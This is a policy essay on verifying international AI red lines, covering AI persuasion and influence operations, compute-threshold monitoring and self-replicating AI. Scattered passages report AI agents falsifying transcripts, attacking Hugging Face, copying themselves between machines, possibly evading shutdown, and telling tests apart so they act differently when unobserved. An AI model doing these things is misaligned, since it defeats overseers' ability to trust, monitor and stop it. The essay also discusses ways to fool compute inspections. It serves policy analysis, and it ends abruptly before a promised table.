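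*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) also directly tests the Global Call's comparison with human experts, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had eight paid hours to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, and it raised over three times as much extra money for Save the Children as fundraisers whose firm had collected for the charity for seven years.

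AI won mainly because it wrote more and faster. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, whether or not the claims were accurate, and people mostly could not tell which were false.

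These results undermine the Global Call's wording in two ways. First, the models that beat the experts were ordinary commercial products, so superhuman persuasion no longer distinguishes dangerous systems from everyday ones, and showing a breach depends almost entirely on proving manipulation at scale. Second, an operator could keep messages short and send them slowly, argue that the system is no more persuasive than a good debater, and still run a million conversations at once.

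Personalization would also be a poor warning sign. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving the AI information about the person added only about 0.4 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Paid participants give a chatbot their attention, which voters seldom do. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders, amateurs and experts together, from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign could respond by repeating the conversations or holding them just before polling day.

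### Four months on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted well over a thousand AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users ask others to change their view and award a "delta" to anyone who succeeds. In some comments, the AI posed as an invented character, including a rape survivor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second AI model first used the earlier posts of the user being answered to guess their age, sex, ethnicity and politics.

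According to the researchers' draft paper, personalized comments earned a delta about 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, against roughly 3% for ordinary commenters. The comparison overstates the AI's persuasiveness, since ordinary commenters are not experts and may write only two lines. But the experiment also suggests that AI persuasion is hard to detect. The forum's users enjoy picking arguments apart, and its rules forbid undisclosed AI comments, yet the researchers reported that no user had suggested AI was writing the experiment's comments.

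Reddit's systems blocked some of the accounts. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only because the researchers wrote to them in March 2025, after it had ended. A hostile government would have had no reason to tell them. The moderators informed users on 26 April. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish.

### Who finds real operations

OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, in May 2024, described five operations that had used its models. They were run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. OpenAI could see what the operators had asked for, such as batches of comments in several languages, and it closed their accounts. Outside researchers had exposed two of the five, the Russian operation Doppelganger and the Chinese operation Spamouflage, years earlier. None of the five seemed to have gained much of an audience by using AI.

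AI companies can also receive tips from outside. In August 2024 Microsoft published details of an Iranian network whose websites posed as American news outlets. OpenAI used those details to search its own records, and about a week later it banned a group of ChatGPT accounts used to write the network's articles and comments. Seeing the whole operation required both Microsoft's information about the websites and OpenAI's records of the writing.

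In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when each persona should like, share or ignore a post. Anthropic thought the campaigns resembled government campaigns but could not confirm that any government was behind them.

Without a company's records, investigators depend on operators' mistakes. In 2024, researchers at Clemson University identified at least 686 accounts on X that had posted more than 130,000 times, largely in support of Republican candidates. Some posts accidentally included the name of the AI model used to write them. The operator apparently started with OpenAI's models, then switched to a downloadable model with its safeguards removed. The researchers showed that the network used AI but could not establish who ran it.

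Insiders' documents can reveal persuasion campaigns that monitoring misses, as they can with secret weapons programs. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked files from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. The files discussed profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and personas run by AI. GoLaxy denied running a bot network.

All these operations were uncovered, and the most skillful operators are probably the least likely to appear in a report. The small audiences of the known operations therefore do not show that covert AI persuasion is ineffective.

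### Why a breach looks like a campaign

Political parties coordinate messages, target voters, exaggerate and hire people to argue for them, and many now use AI to do so. By 11 October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos for the US midterms made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose this, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). Some used AI only in place of stock footage, while others were deepfakes, such as a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. The count leaves out any AI-made videos that the project mistook for real ones. US disclosure rules vary by state, so an unlabeled ad may have been legal.

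Detecting a campaign's effect is even harder than identifying who ran it. If a covert operation held conversations with 10% of a country's voters and changed the votes of 2% of those people, it would shift the result by 0.2 percentage points, enough to decide a very close election. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. A pollster would have to question about 240,000 people to reduce the margin to 0.2 points, and even then the poll would not show why anyone had changed their mind.

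Romania's Constitutional Court had to act on evidence of this kind in 2024. On 24 November Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom few polls had shown as a contender, won the first round of the presidential election. On 4 December the president released intelligence files about a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu involving about 25,000 accounts. The court annulled the election two days later, just before the runoff. Later that month the investigative outlet Snoop reported that Romania's tax authority had traced funding for one part of the campaign to the National Liberal Party, a rival of Georgescu's. The party said that others had hijacked its advertising.

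AI played little part in these accusations, but investigators of an AI campaign would face the same problems. The videos were public, but nobody has established how many votes they changed. The court could not wait for a full account of who had paid for what. If it had let the runoff go ahead, stronger evidence might have emerged after the winner took office.

### Labels, watermarks and archives

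The AI Act requires chatbot providers to ensure people are told that they are talking to a machine, and publishers to label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The rule for text has a large exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

Labeling messages as AI-generated does little to protect readers from persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their study of expert persuaders, cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. A labeling rule may still help investigators, because a breach of it is much easier to prove than an effect on voters. They would only have to show that AI made a video and that the video had no label.

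Platforms have been slow to pass on the data they receive about where a video came from. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded to eight platforms an AI-made video that carried standard data about its origin. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in a description that they had to click to open.

Text needs a different method. In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland described a watermark added as a model writes. At each step, the model can choose among several plausible next words. Software uses a secret key to select half of the vocabulary, a selection that changes with each word, and makes the model more likely to choose from that half. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the favored words.

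About 50% of the words in human writing should be ones favored by the watermark. If watermarked text contains 70%, a 200-word passage will have about 140 favored words instead of 100, a count that human writing would reach by chance about once in 100 million passages. A 25-word social media post would have about 18 instead of 12 or 13. Roughly 2% of 25-word human posts would reach 18 by chance, so a platform that checked a million of them would wrongly flag more than 20,000.

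Google uses a related watermark in its Gemini chatbot. In 2024 its researchers reported in *Nature* that users saw no loss of quality in a test on nearly 20 million responses. They acknowledged that thorough rewriting or translation weakens the watermark. Anyone running a downloadable model can leave it out. Detectors that look for an AI style instead of a watermark have done worse. In July 2023 OpenAI withdrew one that, in the company's own tests, had caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing.

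Advertising archives record who paid for an ad and roughly how many people saw it, but they depend on advertisers to declare that an ad is political or on platforms to notice. In a 2022 study, Victor Le Pochat and colleagues examined Facebook's decisions on undeclared ads and found that Facebook missed 61% more political ads than it caught. In the United States, 55% of the undeclared ads that Facebook flagged as political were not political.

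Stricter rules can also reduce the evidence. A European regulation that took full effect in October 2025 requires political ads to carry details of their sponsor and targeting, including any use of AI. Meta and Google responded by refusing political ads in the EU. Campaigners can still use ordinary posts and paid influencers, which leave a much smaller archived record.

Access to platform data would help most with proving scale and coordination, since accounts with a common operator often post at the same moments or share links in the same order. Researchers have lost much of this access. X ended free data access in 2023, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and academics used to track how posts spread. EU law now gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest platforms, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing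 researchers and keeping a deficient ad archive. But even with good access to posts, researchers would not see the logins and devices behind the accounts, which usually only the platform can see.

### The danger to legitimate speech

A vague ban on persuasion would give governments a new reason to silence their critics. The Global Call's example of operations against "social stability" is especially risky, because authoritarian governments already describe peaceful dissent in such terms. Governments have already used laws against false information against their critics. In March 2022, Russia made spreading "false information" about its army punishable by up to 15 years in prison, and it used the law against opponents of the war in Ukraine. Singapore first used its 2019 law on online falsehoods to order an opposition politician to correct a Facebook post. Democracies also face constitutional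 limits. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it violated freedom of speech.

False accusations would also weaken the ban. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders had a 30% chance of detecting a covert campaign, a 15% chance of then proving that it crossed the line and a 40% chance of attributing it. To deter a violation, the penalty would have to exceed 55 times the violator's gain. If lawful campaigners faced a 1% risk of the same penalty, it would have to exceed 125 times the gain.

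Defenders of a ban can reply that it need not restrict opinions. The European Commission distinguishes manipulation, which usually relies on hidden techniques, from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and gives people accurate information to judge for themselves. It also wants the prohibition interpreted narrowly. The distinction is sensible when a court independent of the government applies it, but less reassuring where officials themselves decide what counts as accurate. Much ordinary campaigning would also fail the accuracy test.

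A ban on conduct would be safer. States could promise not to run networks of AI personas that pose as another country's citizens. This rule would not affect critics who post under their own names. An accuser would have to prove that the personas were fake, that AI ran them and that a government was responsible. They would not have to prove that the messages were false, were more persuasive than an expert's or changed any votes. Attributing a network to a government would still be difficult.

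The narrower ban would leave domestic manipulation to national law. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that a marketing company in the Philippines had used ChatGPT to write large numbers of short comments praising the country's president, which fake accounts then appeared to post on TikTok and Facebook. No foreign government was involved, so the operation would not have breached the ban.

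## Training past capability thresholds

A ban on training past some threshold looks like the easiest of the five lines to check from outside, because training one of the most advanced AI models takes tens of thousands of specialized chips and as much electricity as a town. A covert persuasion campaign, by comparison, can run on a few rented servers. Outsiders can use power bills and satellite images to judge how much computing someone has done, but not what the finished model can do, which is what supporters of the ban care about.

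### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶.

Neither the European nor the Californian law forbids training a model past its computation threshold. In Europe, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. In California, frontier developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. A company that met these duties could lawfully train a model with a hundred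 times the threshold amount of computation. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but this power doesn't cover training.

Capability thresholds describe what a model can do, and appear mostly in companies' own safety frameworks. OpenAI's conditional promise to halt development at a critical level of cyber ability comes closest to a ban. But OpenAI chose the threshold, runs the tests and can rewrite the framework.

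People who want a real ban tend to favor limits on compute, because inspectors can count it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that states prevent any training run beyond an agreed number of operations, partly by controlling who can buy and operate the chips. It rejects tests of dangerous ability as the main trigger because testers can miss dangers nobody has thought of. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, published a draft treaty that would forbid training beyond 10²⁴ operations. Several models on the market in 2024 had already exceeded that limit.

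### The size of a training run

Engineers estimate the computation in a training run with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it trains on. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

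An outsider who estimates training compute from a model's total size can be badly wrong. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct estimate is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Counting every parameter would make the estimate 18 times as large and wrongly put the model over the European threshold.

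The formula also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. SB 53 counts later stages too, and these need a separate estimate.

To estimate how conspicuous a training run of 10²⁶ operations would be, suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking. Then 20,000 chips would do 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and finish in about 145 days, drawing 28 megawatts throughout.

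| Chips | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 579 days | 7 MW |
| 20,000 | 145 days | 28 MW |
| 200,000 | about 15 days | 280 MW |

Each of these runs uses the same energy, about 97 gigawatt-hours. A violator can therefore choose between a short run that draws as much power as a city and a long one that draws as much as a few thousand homes. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the same training run would use less energy on them.

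The choice of threshold matters at least as much. A developer could breach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations by running 200 chips for 145 days. The chips would draw 280 kilowatts, which is unremarkable for a large office building.

### What could give a run away

Chip sales are a good place to start monitoring, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onward instead of hunting for secret data centers. Secret sites may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at training one model across many small sites. With permission, inspectors could begin at once using existing technology. They could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave.

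Chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers in known places. Because nothing travels faster than light, the delay would limit how far away a chip could be. A reply within a thousandth of a second, for example, would mean that the chip is less than 150 kilometers from the server. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from a different machine.

A register of chips would have gaps from the start. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China the year before, despite American export controls. Their middle estimate was 140,000. At the speed assumed above, that many chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in three weeks.

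Satellite images can show a data center's cooling equipment and electrical substation, and the power company knows how much electricity the center uses. It is hard to identify what the center is doing, because it would look much the same from above whether it was training a banned model, training a permitted one or answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to six stronger methods. The table combines the paper's assessment of those six with Scher and Thiergart's view of inspections.

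| Method | What it could show | State of readiness in 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips | Whether declared chips are still in place | Possible at once, given access |
| Whistleblower programs | Secret sites, false records | Ready |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in the official account | Simple, but liars may succeed |
| Intelligence agencies | Any part of a violation | In use for other treaties |
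| Security features in chips | What each chip has been running | Some are common, but a determined state could defeat them |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the data traffic fits the declared work | Still research |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work adds up | Still research |

Security features, taps and sensors would help inspectors check a data center's records. Scher and Thiergart call the basic method compute accounting. The operator declares what every chip has done, inspectors confirm what they can, and the site passes if the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a banned training run.

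A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 20,000 chips has 175 million chip-hours in a year, so to rule out a banned run of this size, inspectors would have to confirm how at least 60% of those hours were used. At a site with 200,000 chips, the same run would use about 4% of the year's chip-hours, and inspectors would have to confirm more than 96%.

Inspectors could rerun random samples of that work, rather than all of it, on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. If 4% of the declared work were fake and a rerun always exposed a fake, 100 samples would have a 98% chance of catching at least one. But trusted computers and reliable detection are both hard to achieve. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to pass a partial rerun as an open problem.

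A cruder method would limit the connections between groups of chips. During ordinary training, chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's parameters. One full set of corrections for a model the size of Llama 3.1 is about 800 gigabytes, while a chatbot's answer is a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast internal connections and very slow external ones, so that each group could serve customers but could not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the hardware but not to the operator's code. Researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, which weakens this method. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind described a way to reduce communication about 500-fold in tests on small models.

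Whistleblowing requires no new hardware. Whistleblowers exposed the Novichok program, though only after two decades. Baker and colleagues warn that their usefulness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. As AI does more of the work of building models, a secret program could involve fewer people who might talk.

Attributing a training run to its developer is usually as easy as attributing a hidden weapons factory to its owner, but it is harder when the developer rents the servers. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives. Their company had rented about 300 servers there to train a model and planned to take the result home. With the usual eight chips each, those servers could perform about 10²⁵ operations in four months. Malaysia could have identified the building,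 but it would have needed the landlord's records to identify the developer.

Under the deterrence condition, trustworthy records would greatly reduce the penalty needed to deter a violator. For example, satellites might give outsiders a 90% chance of noticing the site, a 10% chance of then proving that a banned run took place there, and a 95% chance of attributing it. The penalty would have to be nearly 12 times the violator's gain. If the records raised the chance of proving that the run took place to 80%, a penalty of 1.5 times the gain would be enough.

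Records help only at sites that inspectors know about. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failures in the strongest systems for checking nuclear agreements. An earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Other states discovered these secret programs, or the violators abandoned them, before anyone built a bomb. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking large training runs would be no harder than what nuclear inspectors already manage. But a training run can finish in weeks, while secret nuclear programs took years, which gave the rest of the world time to recover from the inspectors' mistakes.

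### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* that better monitoring could make an agreement less likely. Daley imagines a deal requiring the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. To check compliance, each side would want to know how many chips the other has, how heavily it uses them and how data moves between them. The same information could also reveal how quickly a country could mobilize its computers in a crisis, or how a leading laboratory organizes its experiments.

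Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between transparency and security for weapons in general. Daley adds that AI makes it worse over time, because better software can draw more secrets out of the same data, including data inspectors collected years earlier. The monitored state responds by sharing less, so the other side becomes less certain and asks for more.

As a crude example of when this would happen, suppose one state insists on a 60% chance of catching a violation, and the other will reveal at most 10 secrets. If each inspection adds 6 percentage points to the chance and reveals 0.9 secrets, ten inspections satisfy both sides. Suppose new software then doubles what each inspection adds to the chance but triples the number of secrets it reveals. Five inspections would be enough to reach 60%, but they would reveal 13.5 secrets, so there would be no deal. If the software had only doubled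 both, five inspections would reveal 9 secrets, the same as before. Better monitoring therefore does harm only if it increases the secrets revealed per inspection by a larger factor than it increases the chance of catching a violation.

Before SALT I, satellites exposed missile silos but little of what was inside. Data centers are probably harder to monitor this selectively, because banned and permitted work can run on the same chips. Daley proposes designing monitoring that reveals only whether a state is complying, in a way that the state can check for itself. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work against a government's intelligence service.

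Politics would also affect how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither government based its number on seismology. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to present every imaginable way to cheat as proof that nobody can verify it. He also concedes that good monitoring cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A government that expected a lasting advantage from winning the race would have little reason to accept either monitoring or restraint.

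### How ability can grow without a larger run

Even a perfect count of operations would not measure what a model can do. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, though the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months.

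If the computation needed for a given ability halves every 8 months, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take an eighth as many in two years. A ban at 10²⁶ would then allow models that its drafters had wanted to stop. Regulators could lower the threshold, and the AI Act already lets the European Commission revise its own without a new law. But a threshold that kept up with ability would become harder to enforce each year, because the smallest banned training run would shrink. Over those two years, a 145-day run would go from needing 20,000 chips and 28 megawatts to needing 2,500 chips and 3.5 megawatts.

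More efficient training methods weaken a ban meant to keep a particular ability out of everyone's reach much more than one meant to slow the leaders. A developer that wants the world's best model will probably still need an enormous data center, because rivals can use the same methods with more chips.

Some of the improvement comes from better data and model designs, which a chip inspector would not notice. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public training data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of California's threshold, so the proportions may differ for large models. Still, a laboratory could train models much more efficiently just by choosing its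 text more carefully.

OpenAI's figures suggest that pretraining has improved unusually fast this year. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's models predict a fixed sample of its code that it kept out of their training. Researchers call the error in these predictions pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, plots the results for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, the number of equally likely options the model effectively chooses between used to fall by 2% a year and now falls by 14%.

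The speed-up is less certain than this ratio suggests. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times, depending on how one draws the trend, and that two broad indexes of AI ability show no matching break. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI may simply have been catching up. On this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once.

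Outsiders had a chance to notice if OpenAI used more chips, but not if it used better methods, so the difference matters to anyone enforcing a compute threshold. The published loss figures alone don't show which it used.

Pachocki wants developers to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes his plan, in which each laboratory would promise not to cross a given level of loss until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a certain milestone. Loss tracks ability more closely than compute does, but a breach of a loss limit would be much harder to observe than a breach of a compute limit, because a training run gives off heat that outsiders could detect, while its loss is a number on the developer's computers.

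Comparing models from different laboratories would also be difficult. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores depend on the test data and on how each model divides text into tokens. An inspector would need to run every laboratory's model on the same secret text and adjust for differences in tokenization. If the text leaked, developers could train on it and make their models' loss misleadingly low, though under a ban they would have more reason to make it look higher.

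Loss also doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers this a serious drawback of any limit based on loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of ability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). A limit on pretraining would give laboratories a reason to do more reinforcement learning instead. By Mowshowitz's reading of the OpenAI data, pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the company's models became far more useful.

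A compute threshold that includes reinforcement learning would cover some of this training, since it also requires chips. But during reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time generating text, as it does when serving customers, so limits on the connections between chips would do less to prevent this kind of training.

Finally, a finished model can do better when its operator lets it work on a problem for longer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Early in the shift to reasoning models, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that laws on advanced AI assumed more capable models would come from larger pretraining runs.

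Extra reasoning by a model leaves almost no trace. A model the size of Llama 3.1 needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it generates. A million tokens of reasoning, the length of several novels, would in principle take one of the chips in the example above about half an hour, and an inspector could not detect that with a power meter.

### Testing the model itself

A capability threshold avoids the problem of proxies, but someone with access to the model has to test it. A high score proves that the model has an ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because it might succeed with better instructions, more tools or more time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Girit, Hariharan and Shor found in *Measuring alignment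 eval tells* (2026) that recent models can increasingly distinguish tests of their conduct from tests of their ability. Models might therefore behave differently when nobody is testing them.

A developer could also cross a capability threshold by accident. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting AI development, said of OpenAI's figures that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Under a ban, developers would therefore have to test unfinished models during training and stop when one came close to the threshold. Baker's example of such a rule is that training must stop once a model's offensive cyber ability reaches a set level on an objective test.

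Al Ramiah and colleagues would use both kinds of threshold. Compute would trigger the ban, and regulators would use broad tests of ability to decide when to lower the compute threshold. If a new model matched an older one with half the compute, the threshold would fall. This seems a sensible way to keep the rule up to date, but regulators would need truthful figures for the compute behind each model, including models from uncooperative countries.

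### Why discovery after training may be too late

A trained model is a file, and inspectors cannot confirm that a violator has deleted every copy of it. Llama 3.1's parameters, stored in a common format, take up about 810 gigabytes. They fit on a single portable drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in 11 minutes. Sealing the data center and dismantling every chip in it would not remove a copy stored elsewhere. Disarmament is easier to verify under a chemical weapons ban, because inspectors can at least weigh the stock that a violator gives up.

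Daley writes that a system that detects a banned run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". The time available to stop a run depends on how many chips it uses. Suppose other states cannot stop a run until 30 days after it starts. A run on 20,000 chips would still have 115 days to go, but a run on 200,000 chips, though ten times as conspicuous, would have ended two weeks before they could act.

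Building a site for 200,000 chips takes much longer than 15 days, so other states would usually know that the capacity existed. That knowledge would be of limited help, because by 2026 large AI companies operate such sites for ordinary business, and a government could take one over for a fortnight. Only continuous monitoring would give a useful warning, so Daley asks for chips that report on the work during training and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

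Stopping a run before it crosses the threshold has limited value because developers save copies of the model throughout training to recover from faults. If inspectors interrupted a run at 90% of the permitted limit, the developer would keep a lawful model almost as capable as the banned one. Any threshold on a continuous scale has this flaw, so drafters would have to set the limit well below the level they fear.

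### Government access before release

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would let the government examine their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in practice the government has been more forceful, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

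These cases show that a government can act quickly on what it learns about a model. But the framework applies only when a company is preparing a release, by which time training is over and the model file exists. Models can also cause harm during internal testing, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The framework might never apply to a developer that built a model for its own use or for an army.

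Other states cannot observe this testing. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Even if American officials examined every model carefully, China would have only their word for what they found.

### Whether outsiders can audit development

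In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), legal scholars Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Scher and Thiergart found that most of the technical methods they reviewed needed years of research, but they think physical access can often substitute for missing technology, and that states with enough political will could verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon.

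Companies have begun to accept limited outside scrutiny. Six have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed in September, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to go further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for legislation that include audits, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and evaluators who work inside a company with an employee's access, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

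An evaluator embedded in an AI company could observe things that outsiders can't. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's records could easily check both the wait and the delay. From outside, a data center looks just as busy when it postpones one job and starts another, and the public learned about the delay from Amodei's essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

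Skeptics reply that audits mostly catch mistakes and broken promises by companies that have agreed to an audit. A government that wanted a banned model would build it at an undeclared site, with smuggled chips if necessary, and Baker's nuclear cases suggest that inspectors fail at such sites. Those sites would shrink every year as training became more efficient. Even at a declared site, auditors depend on records that the company controls, and METR's investigators found that agents at OpenAI had falsified parts of some transcripts.

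The skeptics are probably right about secret government programs, at least until someone builds and tests the hardware that Baker and colleagues describe. Their case is weaker for commercial AI in the near future. A few companies currently carry out the largest training runs, and they do so in known buildings, with thousands of employees and with investors to answer to. Such a company would find it difficult to hide a run from a resident auditor and would risk a great deal by trying.

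Foreign governments also have to trust the checks on an international red line. An auditor whom an American company hires under an American accord may satisfy US officials, but the Chinese government would want to choose some of the auditors itself. The US government would want the same in China, and neither has offered this to the other.

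## Self-replicating AI systems

A self-replicating AI system obtains computing resources and runs a working copy of itself on them without authorization. Limits on training compute would do little to prevent this, because downloadable models small enough to run on a single server have already copied themselves from machine to machine in tests.

Ordinary copying can look much like self-replication. An AI company may start a thousand extra copies of its chatbot to meet evening demand, but it does so deliberately and on computers it pays for. Self-improvement also differs from self-replication, because the system helps build a more capable successor, which may never leave the laboratory.

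Self-replication is harder to distinguish from ordinary copying when an agent runs a service. Data centers routinely use software that adds copies of a program as demand rises and removes them as it falls. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests in which agents must balance the load on a service, including one in which an automated process keeps shutting parts of it down. An agent that starts another copy of itself in such a test may be evading shutdown or simply carrying out its assigned task.

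### Banning the act or the ability

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading scientists from China and the West. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), written at a meeting in Beijing, proposes that AI systems should not be "able to copy or improve" themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

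The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would ban systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The Beijing statement also targets what a system is able to do, while the World Economic Forum list forbids only the act of copying.

Small differences in wording would determine whether a system breaches the red line. The Beijing statement requires human assistance as well as approval, so a system that could copy itself unaided once someone had approved the copying would still be in breach. The statement also covers the creation of new systems "of similar or greater abilities", which stops a developer from arguing that a slightly altered copy is a different system. But this clause would not cover a strong model that installed a weaker one.

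The phrase "without explicit human authorization" does little to narrow a ban on the ability to self-replicate. A system that can copy itself with permission has the skills to do it without permission, so the Global Call's wording could cover almost any capable agent.

A ban could apply when someone builds a self-replicating AI system, when someone publishes it, or when unauthorized copies start running. The table applies the deterrence condition to each case, again with illustrative numbers.

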